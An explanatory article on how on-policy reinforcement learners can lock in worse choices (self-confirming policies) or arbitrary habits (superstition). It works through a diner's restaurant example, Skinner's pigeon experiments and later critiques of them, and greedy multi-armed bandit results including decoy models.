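# Self-confirming policies and superstitious behavior in on-policy reinforcement learning

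## How a learner that follows its own policy chooses its own evidence

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods by which a system learns from the consequences of its actions. The system acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts its behavior to get higher scores in future, without ever being shown the right answer. Engineers have used these methods to build programs that play board games, steer robots and hold conversations. Psychologists had developed closely related ideas much earlier to describe how animals learn.

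A learner that follows its own policy sees results only for the actions it takes. If it underestimates a good action and stops taking it, it also stops getting the evidence that would correct the mistake. This matters because developers now use reward to shape the behavior of many AI systems, and a preference that a system picked up by chance may persist through more training if that training draws only on the system's own choices.

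### The learning cycle

In each situation, the learner, or agent, takes an action and receives a reward, which is a single number. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Many agents also keep an estimated action value for every action, which is a regularly updated forecast of its reward. An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate is greedy.

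A diner moves to a town with two restaurants, one on the corner and one by the station. On a scale of ten, meals at the corner restaurant are worth 6 to her on average and meals at the station restaurant are worth 8, but she does not know this. She tries each place once. Her meal at the corner restaurant is a typical 6, but the cook at the station restaurant is off sick, and her meal there is a 3.

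Going to one restaurant or the other is her action, her enjoyment is the reward, and her estimates now stand at 6 and 3. After each further meal she revises the estimate for the place where she ate:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward − old estimate)

The step size α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far one meal moves the estimate. If α is 1/n at the nth meal in the same place, the estimate is the average of her meals there. She then uses the updated estimates to choose where to eat next, and revises only the estimate for the place she chooses.

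If she is greedy, she goes to the corner from now on. Her estimate for it stays around 6, and she never returns to the station unless a run of bad meals pulls the corner's average below 3. She loses 2 points an evening. Two ordinary meals by the station, each scoring 8, would raise its average to (3 + 8 + 8)/3, or about 6.3, and she would switch.

Good luck would not have misled her for as long. If her first meal at the corner had been a 10, she would have gone back, eaten several 6s and lowered her opinion. Denrell (2024) analyses this asymmetry, called the hot stove effect, in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*. Learners return to options they overrate and discover the mistake, but they avoid options they underrate, so those mistakes persist.

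Earlier theory of the effect assumed that the learner stops sampling a disappointing option. Denrell shows that the bias persists even if the learner only samples it less. In one example, payoffs have a true mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Every learner samples twice, then takes ten more samples if the first two averaged above zero and only one more if they did not. The expected final average is −0.141, and 58.7 percent of learners underestimate the true mean. The bias arises because later samples dilute a good start more than a bad one. If the first two samples average +1, ten more bring the expected final average down to 1/6, but if they average −1, one more brings it up only to −2/3.

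Better statistical reasoning only partly corrects this bias. Bayesian learners, who account for how much evidence supports each result, make errors that cancel out across the population. Yet Denrell proves that when payoffs and prior beliefs are both normally distributed, more than half of these learners still end with an estimate below their prior mean. Learners who keep returning, however rarely, lose the bias as they collect more samples, but the greedy diner keeps it because he has stopped returning.

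Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, attribute the greedy learner's failure to partial feedback, in which each round reveals only the reward of the chosen option. In their running example, a doctor sees how a patient responds to the prescribed treatment but not how the same patient would have responded to a different one. If every round revealed the reward of every option, a greedy learner would do well, even though it would still have to decide before seeing all the data. Supervised learning provides this full feedback through labelled examples, so a program classifying a photograph of a cat receives the label "cat" whatever it guesses.

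### Learning from one's own choices and from someone else's

So far each choice has ended the matter. In most problems an action also leads to a new situation, where the agent must choose again, and the worth of the action depends on what comes after. Suppose the diner first picks a restaurant and then, at the table, a dish. SARSA and Q-learning, two standard methods for estimating action values in such problems, differ in one term:

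SARSA: Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Q-learning: Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a) ]

Here Q(s, a) is the estimated value of action a in situation s, r is the reward, s′ is the next situation and a′ is the action the agent takes there. SARSA stands for state, action, reward, state, action, where "state" means situation. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives less weight to later rewards. The brackets contain the difference between the new target and the old estimate, and α again sets how much of that difference to close. SARSA calculates its target from the action the agent takes next, whereas Q-learning uses the next action with the highest estimate, whether or not the agent takes it.

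Suppose the diner has walked to the station restaurant, the walk brings no reward, and γ is 1. At the table her estimates are 3 for the fish and 9 for the lamb, and on a whim she orders the fish. SARSA's target for "go to the station" is 3, and Q-learning's is 9. With SARSA she learns the restaurant's value given how she actually orders, including her whims, while with Q-learning she learns what its value would be if she ordered the dish she rates highest.

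SARSA is therefore an on-policy method, meaning that it learns only from actions the current policy has picked. If it is given a friend's diary of meals, it will estimate what the restaurant is worth to somebody with the friend's habits. Q-learning can properly use the diary because its target does not depend on which dish the friend ordered next. The diary is off-policy data, which is experience produced by anything other than the current policy, such as older versions of the agent, other agents, people, or deliberate random trials.

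The advantage is limited because Q-learning too learns nothing about an action that is absent from its data. Suppose the diner has never ordered the lamb, and her estimate for it is still the 0 she started with. Her highest estimate is then 3, for the fish, and both methods give the same target. The two targets agree whenever the agent is greedy, since its next action is the one with the highest estimate. The proofs that Q-learning arrives at correct values assume that every action in every situation keeps occurring. The extent to which data contains the actions one wants to evaluate is usually called coverage. No update rule can supply it, so the diner can learn about the lamb from her friend's diary only if the friend eats it.

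### Self-confirming policies

A self-confirming policy is one that looks best on the evidence it generates, although untried actions would do better. This working definition is modeled on self-confirming equilibrium in game theory, where players' observations never contradict their beliefs, even though their beliefs about moves nobody makes may be false.

In the simple choice between restaurants, let q be the true average reward of an action and Q the agent's estimate of it. The diner goes to the corner restaurant every evening because Q(corner) = 6 is higher than Q(station) = 3. Her estimate for the corner is correct, since q(corner) is also 6, but q(station) is 8. Each visit to the corner tests the estimate that is already correct and gives her no evidence that her estimate for the station is too low.

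Three conditions hold such a policy in place:

1. Choices follow estimates. The agent takes what it currently rates highest.
2. Evidence follows choices. Results come in only for the actions the agent takes.
3. The results of the chosen action carry too little information about the others.

If any of these conditions fails, the mistake may be discovered. If the diner sometimes tosses a coin to pick the restaurant, her choices on those nights don't depend on her estimates. This is a crude form of exploration, which means choosing an action partly to learn from it. A friend's diary gives her evidence that her own choices did not produce. And if she learns that one cook runs both kitchens, she can use dinners at the corner restaurant as evidence about the one at the station.

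The third condition varies most between problems. Foster and Rakhlin distinguish problems in which one option's results carry no information about the others from problems in which the options share structure that a learner can exploit. A neural network generalizes from one action to another whether or not the inference is sound, so in large systems the condition probably holds to varying degrees, and the generalization can spread a mistake as well as correct it.

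This can happen even to a careful learner. BIDSA's *Self Confirming Equilibrium* (2022), a plain-language account from Bocconi University of work by the economist Pierpaolo Battigalli and his co-authors, describes a central bank that sets monetary policy, watches the outcome and revises its beliefs. When the present policy gives tolerable results, the bank may believe that trying another isn't worthwhile. A fairly patient bank will give up some immediate benefit to learn, but according to BIDSA this willingness vanishes in the long run, which can leave the bank with an inferior policy permanently. The diner is in much the same position, because a 6 is a decent dinner and she expects only a 3 at the station.

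### Keeping a useless action and dropping a good one

Superstitious behavior is easily confused with a self-confirming policy, but the two errors start in opposite ways. A superstitious learner keeps up an action because reward has followed it, although the action does not affect the reward. Suppose, for example, that the diner wore a green scarf on a night when the corner restaurant served her a good dinner, and she has worn it to dinner ever since. The classic case is the psychologist B. F. Skinner's pigeons, which got food on a timer whatever they did. Their food was non-contingent, meaning that it came regardless of behavior, whereas contingent reward depends on what the learner did. The quality of the diner's meal is contingent on the restaurant but not on the scarf.

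She made a different mistake with the station restaurant. After one piece of bad luck, she gave up an action that does improve the reward.

Learners correct overestimates by returning to what they overrate and seeing the results. This doesn't correct her belief in the scarf, because she doesn't overrate evenings with it. Dinner averages 6 on those evenings, and each one matches her forecast. Her mistake is thinking that dinner without the scarf would be worse. Only an evening without it could correct her, and even then she would lose a reason to wear it without gaining a reason to leave it at home. A few evenings at the station would give her a positive reason to change.

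An arbitrary preference doesn't always make her worse off. Wearing the scarf, for example, is harmless. If her ritual were instead to walk twice round the block in the rain before going in, her policy would be self-confirming as well as superstitious, because she would be better off walking straight in, which she never tries. A harmless preference doesn't make a policy self-confirming. If the two restaurants were equally good and she had settled on one by accident, she couldn't do better by switching, and she might still stay even if she knew everything about both kitchens.

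So a learner's persisting in an arbitrary habit is weak evidence that its learning has failed, because it has no incentive to drop a habit that doesn't lower its reward. But a harmless habit can become harmful when conditions change. In July the scarf is uncomfortable, and a diner who has always worn it has no experience of dinner without it to compare with her discomfort.

### Four questions for every case

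The same four questions apply to pigeons, central banks and language models. For the diner and her two restaurants they are easy to answer.

1. What does the learner wrongly prefer? The corner restaurant.
2. What evidence would correct the preference? A couple of ordinary meals by the station.
3. Why does that evidence not arrive? Her low estimate keeps her away, and nobody else's meals enter her averages.
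4. What makes it arrive? Anything that sends her back there against her estimates, such as a coin toss or a colleague's birthday party, or else a report from someone who eats there.

Some learners keep no estimates of reward that can be checked against the truth. A pigeon presumably does not store an average reward for each action, and some algorithms adjust action probabilities directly without predicting each action's reward. For these learners, "prefers" can only mean that the policy gives an action a high probability, and the preference is wrong when the available rewards do not justify it.

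## Skinner's pigeons and the reinforcement of actions that do nothing

When Skinner gave hungry pigeons food on a timer in the 1940s, most of them developed rituals. His report is still the usual source for the idea that reward can reinforce an action that has no effect. Later experiments confirmed that pigeons behave oddly under these conditions but cast doubt on Skinner's explanation.

### The experiment

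*'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (Skinner, 1948) describes eight pigeons kept at 75 percent of their well-fed weight and put in a cage for a few minutes a day. A clock swung a food hopper into reach for five seconds, typically every 15 seconds, whatever the bird was doing. Six of the birds developed rituals so distinct that two observers could agree perfectly when counting them. One bird turned counter-clockwise two or three times between feedings. Another thrust its head into an upper corner of the cage, and a third tossed its head as if lifting an invisible bar. Two swung their heads from side to side, and one made brushing movements toward the floor without touching it. Skinner had not seen any of these behaviors to any noticeable degree before the hopper began to appear.

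Skinner attributed these behaviors to accidental reinforcement. A bird tends to repeat whatever it happened to be doing when food arrived. If food comes again soon enough, it is likely to arrive during the same behavior and strengthen it further. Some repetitions go unrewarded and some food arrives during other behavior, but Skinner thought the coincidences were frequent enough to outweigh these cases.

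On this account, short intervals between meals work better because the next meal is more likely to follow the same act as the last one, and the pigeon has less time to repeat that act unrewarded. Two seconds after a meal, a pigeon is nearly always close to the hopper and facing it, but after ten seconds it could be anywhere in the cage doing almost anything. Skinner found 15-second intervals very effective and one-minute intervals much less so, although an established ritual could survive longer gaps.

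Skinner followed one bird for many hours, feeding it once a minute. Its ritual began as a sharp turn of the head and gradually became a hop from the right foot to the left. When Skinner stopped the food, the bird hopped more than 10,000 times before the hopping nearly stopped. He restarted the food and the hop came back. After he extinguished the hop a second time and restarted the food again, it never reappeared. The bird began walking about the cage instead, perhaps because food had happened to arrive while it was walking.

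With the clock off, no food came whether the bird hopped or stood still, so the 10,000 hops measure only how long the habit lasted after the food stopped. They don't show whether the bird could have learned, while food was still arriving, that hopping made no difference.

### A model of the loop

Skinner's account needs no estimates of reward, only a rule by which food makes the preceding act more likely. Suppose a pigeon has two actions, turning and bobbing, and food follows every action, whichever it chooses. Let p be the probability that it turns:

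after turning, p becomes p + a(1 − p)

after bobbing, p becomes p − ap

Here a is the step size. The bird turns with probability p and bobs with probability 1 − p, so the expected change is

p × a(1 − p) − (1 − p) × ap = 0

On average, then, the rule favors neither action. An individual bird nevertheless drifts toward one of them. The quantity p(1 − p) measures how undecided it is, from 0.25 when p is one half down to 0 when p is 0 or 1. After a turn this quantity becomes (1 − a)(1 − p)(p + a(1 − p)), and after a bob it becomes (1 − a)p(1 − p + ap). Weighting the two results by their probabilities and adding them gives

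expected new value of p(1 − p) = (1 − a²) × p(1 − p)

Each reward therefore shrinks the expected value of p(1 − p) by the same factor. If a is 0.1, the factor is 0.99, and the expected value falls to 1 percent of its starting value after about 459 rewards, or roughly two hours at one feeding every 15 seconds. If a is 0.01, the same fall takes about 46,000 rewards. In both cases, p gets ever closer to either 0 or 1.

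Because the average of p stays constant, the chance that p ends at 1 equals its starting value. Of a thousand birds that start at p = 0.3, about 300 end up turning and 700 end up bobbing.

A bird in this model does see evidence against its ritual, at least early on, since food also comes when it takes the other action. But the learning rule only strengthens whichever action came just before the food, without comparing how often food follows each one. As p approaches 1, the bird takes the other action too rarely to reverse the trend. It gets no less food as a result, because food follows both actions equally often. In the terms used for the diner and her scarf, its behavior is superstitious but not self-confirming.

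With more than two actions, the same arithmetic applies to each action if all the others are grouped together. Real pigeons should therefore often settle on different acts. If there are ten acts and all are equally likely at first, the chance that four birds settle on the same one is 1 in 1,000. Birds might still settle on the same act if one was common from the beginning, but it should then be that act.

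### Pigeons that end up doing the same thing

Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, tested Skinner's account with six pigeons. Four got food regardless of what they did, every 12 seconds in one condition and at irregular intervals averaging 8 seconds in another. The other two had to peck a key for food from the start, and two of the first four later had to do the same. An observer recorded 16 kinds of behavior second by second, in daily sessions of 64 feedings. One bird had 111 sessions on a single schedule.

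Once the birds' behavior had stabilized, it depended on the time since the last feeding. Soon after a feeding, when no more food was due, the birds made quarter turns, flapped their wings, pecked the floor or moved along the wall. These interim activities, as Staddon and Simmelhag called them, varied from bird to bird. Later in the interval, each bird began a terminal response, which it kept up until the food came. On the 12-second schedule, all four birds pecked at the wall that held the hopper, starting about six to eight seconds after the last feeding. On the irregular schedule, three of the four pecked. The fourth held its head in the hopper opening, but changed to pecking after a switch to the fixed schedule.

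Accidental reinforcement does not explain this agreement, because the birds' accidents should have differed, and so should their final habits. Pecking was not the most common act at the start either. In the early sessions, three of the four birds spent most of their time with their heads in the hopper opening, and this act coincided with food most often. Steele (2019), in *Superstition Experiment (Staddon and Simmelhag 1971)*, reports that one bird did this for more than 90 percent of the last two seconds before food during its first seven sessions. In the two-action model, an act with that starting probability has at least a nine in ten chance of taking over permanently, but the bird abruptly stopped doing it before the eighth session and pecked from then on.

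Pigeons peck when they see food. Staddon and Simmelhag therefore considered a Pavlovian explanation, stimulus substitution, in which the time since the last meal comes to trigger the same response as food. They thought this explained most of their results, but not all. They also suspected that some of Skinner's rituals were interim activities, which early in training can be more striking than the terminal response. The hop was probably not an interim activity, since that bird kept hopping until it was fed.

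*The Basis of Superstitious Behavior* (Timberlake and Lucas, 1985) reports nine experiments, most of them with food every 15 seconds. Within two days, the four birds in the first experiment were often circling away after eating, then returning to the hopper wall, where they stepped from side to side, bumped the wall with their breasts and bobbed their heads. The birds behaved much like one another, as Staddon and Simmelhag's had, but none pecked the wall. In later experiments, some pecking appeared in one of four birds of another strain and in two of four birds that stayed for 50 sessions.

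Several of the experiments bear directly on Skinner's loop:

- *Starting probability.* Timberlake and Lucas trained two birds to peck the wall and two to turn in circles, then made the food free. Both acts were frequent at that point and so had the best chance of coinciding with food. They declined rapidly, and behavior directed at the hopper wall replaced them.
- *Extinction.* Four birds went without food for 12 sessions until they stood almost motionless. When free food returned, they resumed the same movements at the wall. Skinner's single bird had changed its ritual.
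- *Penalty.* Four new birds lost their food if they were near the hopper at any time after the first three seconds of the interval. All four still began stepping and bobbing along the wall. One soon gave it up and two did it less over the following days, but the fourth carried on.

The penalty experiment is hard to reconcile with an accidental origin, because the behavior appeared even though the birds lost food by doing it. Consequences did matter to some extent, since three of the four birds changed what they did. But their new behaviors, standing a little way off or circling, had also appeared in other birds given free food.

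Timberlake and Lucas concluded that Skinner's explanation was wrong. They thought that frequent food brings out movements pigeons already use to search for it. When they moved the hopper to the middle of the floor, two of four birds walked around the center with their heads down, much as pigeons do when they look for scattered grain. Timberlake and Lucas also doubted stimulus substitution, because it predicts more pecking than they found.

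Behavior that was once rewarded can persist after food stops depending on it. In *Effects of prior response-contingent reinforcement on superstitious behavior*, Eldridge, Pear and colleagues (1988) used cameras to track the heads of three pigeons. They first gave the birds free food, regardless of their behavior, then rewarded them for raising their heads into an invisible sphere three centimeters wide near the back of the cage, which none of them had done before. After that, they made the food free again for 20 to 33 sessions. By the end, all three birds still tended to move toward the sphere after eating, two of them on long and regular trips, and then returned to the hopper wall before the next feeding. Timberlake and Lucas had trained their birds to peck and turn for only three days, which may partly explain why so little of that behavior survived.

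Skinner stood by his claim in a later passage, which the B. F. Skinner Foundation reproduces on its *Upon Further Reflection* page. He wrote that he was sure of the observation and had often repeated it as a lecture demonstration. He said that a hungry pigeon given food every twenty seconds soon shows a ritual "of unpredictable topography", meaning that nobody can predict its form.

Researchers agree that a ritual appears but disagree about how unpredictable it is, and a demonstration with one bird can't settle that. Skinner's original report doesn't help much either. It omits the number of sessions and how close each act came to the food, as Steele points out, and its only graph records one bird's hops. Timberlake and Lucas suspected that Skinner mostly watched early sessions, when behavior may vary more, and that he counted any act that became more frequent, regardless of when in the interval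 it occurred. That seems plausible, though they had little direct evidence about what he saw.

Pigeons may also be better judges of cause than Skinner assumed, since he took timing alone to be enough to reinforce an action. *Evolutionary reasons for believing in luck* (Mills, 2011) describes a 1977 experiment in which the psychologist Peter Killeen let pigeons indicate whether an event had followed from their own actions or had occurred at random. The pigeons did as well as people.

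Ingvarsson and Fernandez (2022), in *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules*, reviewed the later evidence and found little support for accidental reinforcement. Some of that evidence comes from clinics, where therapists sometimes give attention or food on a timer to people who injure themselves or behave disruptively. A meta-analysis they cite found that this treatment greatly reduced the problem behavior. If coincidence with reward were enough to strengthen an act, the treatment should often have made the behavior worse. Still, Kansala, Cicek and colleagues (2026), in *Superstitious conditioning shapes the illusory experience of free will under causal determinism*, base a theory of the feeling of free will on Skinner's interpretation.

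### People pressing keys

Experiments with people provide at best weak evidence of lasting rituals. Ingvarsson and Fernandez describe an experiment in which Ono gave 20 students three levers and delivered rewards on a timer. Only three students developed consistent superstitious behavior. In a study by Rey and colleagues, three of nine participants temporarily responded more under random rewards, but the effect did not recur when the experimenters repeated the condition. *Behavior and illusions*, an experiment on the social transmission of superstition, found that the behavior faded or stayed brief in people tested alone but lasted when participants learned in the company of others.

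A feeling of control is easier to produce. Lu, Teng and Zhang (2024), in *The Development of Superstitions in Uncontrollable Environment*, analyzed data from 281 people who played an online game of 100 rounds. In each round, players entered any sequence of four keys to try to find gems. The game gave out gems at random, at an average rate of 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent depending on the group. Players' feeling of control increased with the rate up to 50 percent, then leveled off.

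Players also tried fewer different sequences as the reward rate rose, so those who won most often collected the least evidence about alternatives. Players tended to repeat a sequence after a win and change it after a loss, except in the 90 percent game, where a loss made little difference. Half of the players also had to predict their chance of a reward in every round. This half thought a new sequence was less likely to be rewarded than one they had used before, particularly in the games with high reward rates.

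None of this lowered their winnings, since every sequence earned the same. They were also told to look for sequences that worked, which encourages a belief in control that a timer alone might not produce. Ingvarsson and Fernandez raise a related objection to most studies of people, which is that participants follow rules they make up, so their behavior may not come directly from the rewards.

### Superstition from sensible but limited sampling

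Natural selection leaves animals open to such mistakes partly because some errors do much more harm than others. *The evolution of superstitious and superstition-like behaviour*, a 2009 paper by Foster and Kokko, shows that selection can favor frequent false alarms if an occasional correct response brings a large enough benefit. For example, if a cat causes one in fifty rustles in the grass, and being caught is a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary dive for cover, a mouse should dive at every rustle.

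Unlike that mouse, which makes a single bet, the animal in a model by the biologists Kevin Abbott and Thomas Sherratt (2011) can learn from its choices. The model is a two-armed bandit, a slot machine with two levers, or arms, and the player chooses between them much as the diner chooses between two restaurants. The player knows what one arm pays and has only a prior belief about the other, as their colleague explains in Katatrepsis' *Evolution of superstition* (2011). In the model, a superstition is a choice of the less profitable arm. Abbott and Sherratt worked out the best strategy for balancing immediate reward against information, and players who follow it still sometimes become superstitious.

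A simplified example, in which the animal looks only one attempt ahead, shows how this happens. Suppose the animal finds food on half of its attempts. A ritual beforehand may raise the chance to 0.7 or may do nothing. Food is worth 10 units and the ritual costs 0.5. If w is the animal's belief that the ritual works, the expected gain from performing it is

w × (0.7 − 0.5) × 10 − 0.5

which is positive as long as w is above 0.25. The animal starts with w at 0.5 and updates by Bayes' rule. Each success multiplies the odds that the ritual works by 0.7/0.5, or 1.4, and each failure multiplies them by 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. It gives up the ritual as soon as the expected gain turns negative.

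If the ritual does nothing, 44 percent of such animals are still performing it after ten attempts because they have reasoned correctly from a lucky sample. If the ritual carries a penalty of 0.8 instead, they need more confidence to continue, and only 18 percent are still performing it. At the original penalty, 82 percent of animals that begin 80 percent sure that the ritual works persist.

In Abbott and Sherratt's full model, too, superstitions are more likely when their drawbacks are small relative to their perceived benefit and when prior belief favors them, according to the abstract included in Mills's article. The effect of the number of learning trials depends on the prior. Mills explains that a believer who carries a charm often enough is likely to find out that it doesn't work, whereas a doubter with many trials may have enough good experiences to be persuaded that it does. A plausible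 reason is that a doubter with only a few trials ahead has little to gain from testing the charm.

Killeen, whom Mills also interviewed, thought that the model left out the comfort a ritual may give. People who are never sure they know enough may knock on wood because a semblance of control feels good. A calculation that counts only the ritual's effect on outcomes would not include that benefit.

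This kind of superstition corrects itself more easily than the diner's mistake about the station restaurant. The animal tests the ritual each time it performs it, so in the simplified example it will eventually abandon a useless ritual if it has enough attempts. The superstition lasts because the attempts run out or because the ritual takes too little effort to be worth giving up. If the animal abandons a ritual that does work, it gets no further evidence about it, and the greedy learner has the same problem.

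### What carries over to artificial learners

If Skinner misread his pigeons, they are poor evidence that accidental rewards give a learner arbitrary habits. The arithmetic of the two-action model still holds because it depends only on the update rule. A program that raises the probability of whatever it did before each reward, and makes no comparisons, will drift toward one of two equally good actions.

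Many programs subtract an average reward before updating, so an action becomes more likely only if it did better than usual. When both actions always earn the same reward and the average is accurate, the difference is zero and p does not change. If the rewards vary by chance, the differences are no longer always zero and some drift can return, which matters for language models trained on random rewards.

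The pigeon experiments also suggest a way to find out where a useless habit came from. Developers can train several copies of a system from the same starting point, varying only the chance events of training. If the copies acquire different habits, accidental reinforcement is a reasonable explanation. If they all acquire the same one, it more likely comes from something they share, such as a feature of the task or tendencies present before the reward training began. Timberlake and Lucas's birds shared an evolved way of searching for food, and a neural network that has already learned from a large body of text also starts with strong tendencies.

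A habit may also have been useful once. Eldridge and colleagues' birds kept visiting the sphere after the visits had stopped earning food. In the two-action model, suppose that training raised p to 0.95 while the habit was useful, and that both actions now always earn the same reward. The expected change in p is then zero, so p has no tendency to return to 0.5, and the habit has a 95 percent chance of becoming permanent.

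## A two-armed bandit that gives up on the better arm

The pigeons in the two-action model lost nothing by settling on one act, because food followed both acts equally often. A greedy learner can settle just as quickly when one action is better, and if it settles on the worse one, it keeps getting less reward than it could. The multi-armed bandit is the simplest problem in which to work out how often this happens and how much reward the learner loses.

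### Arms, rounds and regret

A bandit problem can have any number of arms. Each arm gives random rewards with a fixed mean that the learner does not know. In each round, the learner pulls one arm and sees only that arm's reward.

Regret is the expected reward a learner misses by not pulling the best arm every time. Jedor, Louëdec and Perchet (2021), in *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits*, write the regret after T rounds in two equivalent ways:

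R(T) = T × μ* − E[μ(a₁) + … + μ(a_T)] = Σ Δ(a) × E[N(a)]

Here μ(a) is the mean reward of arm a, μ* is the highest mean, a₁ to a_T are the arms the learner pulls, and E is the expected value. In the second version, Δ(a) is the arm's gap, μ* − μ(a), and N(a) is the number of times the learner pulls it. Each pull of an inferior arm adds that arm's gap to the total.

Every learner has some regret, because it must try the arms to learn about them. If total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds (sublinear regret), the average loss per round shrinks toward zero. Bandit researchers usually treat linear regret as failure, because the average loss then never approaches zero.

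### One unlucky pull

Suppose arm A pays 1 with probability 0.4 and otherwise pays 0, while arm B pays 1 with probability 0.8. The learner pulls each arm once. From then on it pulls whichever has the higher average and breaks ties at random. Its first two results largely decide its future:

| First result from A | First result from B | Probability | What the learner does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.08 | Pulls A forever |
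| 0 | 1 | 0.48 | Pulls B forever |
| 0 | 0 | 0.12 | Alternates at random until one arm pays, then pulls that arm forever |
| 1 | 1 | 0.32 | Compares the arms for longer and nearly always ends up with B |

In the top row, B's average is 0. A's average stays above 0 because it includes a success, which makes it at least 1/n after n pulls. The learner therefore never returns to B and loses 0.4 a round.

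When both arms start with a 0, the learner settles permanently on the first one to give a reward, for the same reason. In each round until then, it has a 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 chance of getting a reward from A and a 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 chance of getting one from B. It therefore settles on A one time in three, which adds another 4 percentage points to the chance of failure. The bottom row adds at most 1.5 percentage points, so between 12 and 14 percent of learners end up stuck on A.

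Over the 1,000 rounds after the two trials, a learner stuck from the start loses an average of 400 points. The average loss over all learners is at least 0.12 × 400, or 48 points, although hardly any learner loses 48, since most settle on B early and lose little. Jedor and colleagues give a more extreme example, with arms that pay 0.9 and 0.1 on average. The greedy learner has at least a 1 percent chance of giving up on the better arm and an 81 percent chance of having no regret after the first pulls.

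More rounds don't help, because the learner spends them all on A. One more pull of B would have a 4/5 chance of success, and a success would raise B's average to 1/2. Once A's average has settled near 0.4, such a success would make the learner choose B again, at least in the next round.

An underestimate of the better arm becomes permanent only if it is below the worse arm's true mean. If B's average had stopped at 0.5, A's average would eventually have dropped below it, and the learner would have tried B again.

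Starting with more pulls of each arm makes such an underestimate less likely, but by less than one might expect. With five pulls each, the chance that B fails every time is 0.2⁵, or 0.03 percent. But B can also be stranded by a single success in five, which is twenty times as likely, provided A's average never drops to 0.2. Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023), in *Bandit Social Learning*, prove a general bound of this kind for two arms whose means are not too close to 0 or 1. If the learner starts with N₀ pulls of each, its chance of never pulling the better arm again is at least of the order of

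(1/√N₀) × e^(−c × N₀ × Δ²)

where Δ is the gap between the arms and c is a constant. When the arms are close enough that Δ is below about 1/√N₀, the exponential factor hardly matters, and it takes four times as many initial pulls to halve the bound. For arms as far apart as A and B, the exponential factor takes over quickly, and a few dozen pulls of each would make failure rare.

### Decoys

So far, results from one arm have carried no information about the other. The diner would have better prospects if she knew that the same cook ran both kitchens, and many real problems have similar structure. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) characterizes exactly when knowing such structure keeps a greedy learner from getting stuck on a worse arm.

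Their learner starts with a list F of possible models. Each model f gives a mean reward f(a) for every arm, and one model on the list, f*, is true. After some initial pulls, the learner repeats two steps. It finds the model that best fits all the results so far, by minimizing the sum of squared errors

Σ (f(a_s) − r_s)²

over past rounds s, where r_s is the reward in round s. Then it pulls the arm that this model rates highest.

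A decoy is a false model whose best arm is truly inferior, but which is right about that arm. In symbols, if a_dec is the decoy's best arm and a* is the truly best arm, then

f_dec(a_dec) = f*(a_dec) < f*(a*)

A learner that adopts the decoy pulls a_dec and gets the rewards the decoy predicts. An inferior arm is self-identifiable if knowing its true mean is enough, given the list of models, to rule it out as the best arm. A problem is self-identifiable if all its inferior arms are, which is equivalent to the list containing no decoy.

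Three short lists, each with the truth and one rival, show the difference:

| True means | Rival model | Rival's best arm | Rival's value for that arm | True value of that arm | Decoy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 0.4, B 0.8 | A 0.4, B 0.2 | A | 0.4 | 0.4 | Yes |
| A 0.4, B 0.8 | A 0.8, B 0.4 | A | 0.8 | 0.4 | No |
| A 0.4, B 0.2 | A 0.4, B 0.8 | B | 0.8 | 0.2 | No |

Suppose the list includes the decoy, and A again pays 1 and B pays 0 on the first pulls. The true model's squared error is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and the decoy's is 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.4. The decoy fits better, so the learner pulls A. Both models make the same prediction for A, so every later result from A adds the same amount to both errors, and the decoy's lead stays at 0.6.

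In the middle row, the learner knows that the two means add up to 1.2 but not which arm has which mean. The same unlucky start gives the rival an error of 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.2, so its lead is even larger, at 0.8, and the learner again pulls A. But the two models now predict different means for A, so each further pull cuts the rival's lead by 0.16 on average, and the learner eventually switches to B.

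The bottom row uses the same two models as the top one, with the truth and the rival swapped. If the learner wrongly rates B at 0.8, it pulls B and discovers the error, just as the diner's good luck would not have misled her for long. Only the model that underrates the better arm works as a decoy, so whether a list of models is safe can depend on which one is true.

A greedy learner that has settled on the worse arm follows a self-confirming policy. It has a false model of the arms, and players in a self-confirming equilibrium can hold the same kind of false model.

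### What the theorem proves

Both halves of Slivkins and colleagues' main theorem depend on the function gap Γ(f), the smallest nonzero difference on any arm between the model f and another model on the list. Let K be the number of arms and T₀ the number of initial pulls.

If the problem is self-identifiable, the greedy learner's expected regret after t rounds is at most

T₀ + (K/Γ(f*))² × O(log t)

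where O(log t) means at most a constant times log t. The learner can't pull an inferior arm often without pinning down its mean. Once it has done so, every model that still fits the data well must give that arm its true value. Self-identifiability then means that none of those models rates the arm highest, so the learner stops pulling it.

If there is a decoy, and the learner starts with one pull of each arm, then with some probability p > 0 it pulls the decoy's best arm in every later round. Its expected regret after t rounds is at least

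(t − T₀) × p × (f*(a*) − f*(a_dec))

which grows linearly. The proof combines two events:

- *A misleading start.* The one result from each arm other than a_dec lands within Γ(f_dec)/2 of what the decoy predicts. For B in the example, this means a poor first result.
- *A steady decoy arm.* The running average of a_dec stays within Γ(f_dec)/2 of its true mean in every later round.

If both events occur, the decoy fits each arm's average at least as well as any other model, and fits better on at least one arm. The learner therefore pulls a_dec. This adds no results from the other arms, so the same argument applies in the next round. The events are independent because they concern different arms, so p is at least the product of their probabilities.

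The theorem assumes normally distributed noise in the rewards, whereas A and B give rewards of 0 or 1. A more general version covers discrete rewards and lets the learner observe more than its reward, as in multi-step reinforcement learning. In that version, a decoy must correctly predict the full distribution of rewards and observations under its own best policy, not just the average reward. Richer feedback therefore makes decoys harder to find but doesn't rule them out.

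The proof shows only that the probability of failure, p, is at least e^(−O(K/Γ(f_dec)²)), which is a very weak bound. With two arms and a function gap of 0.1, K/Γ² is 200. Ignoring the unspecified constant in the exponent, the bound is then e^(−200), or about 10⁻⁸⁷. The true probability may be far higher, as the 12 to 14 percent for A and B suggests, but Slivkins and colleagues acknowledge that it could be very small.

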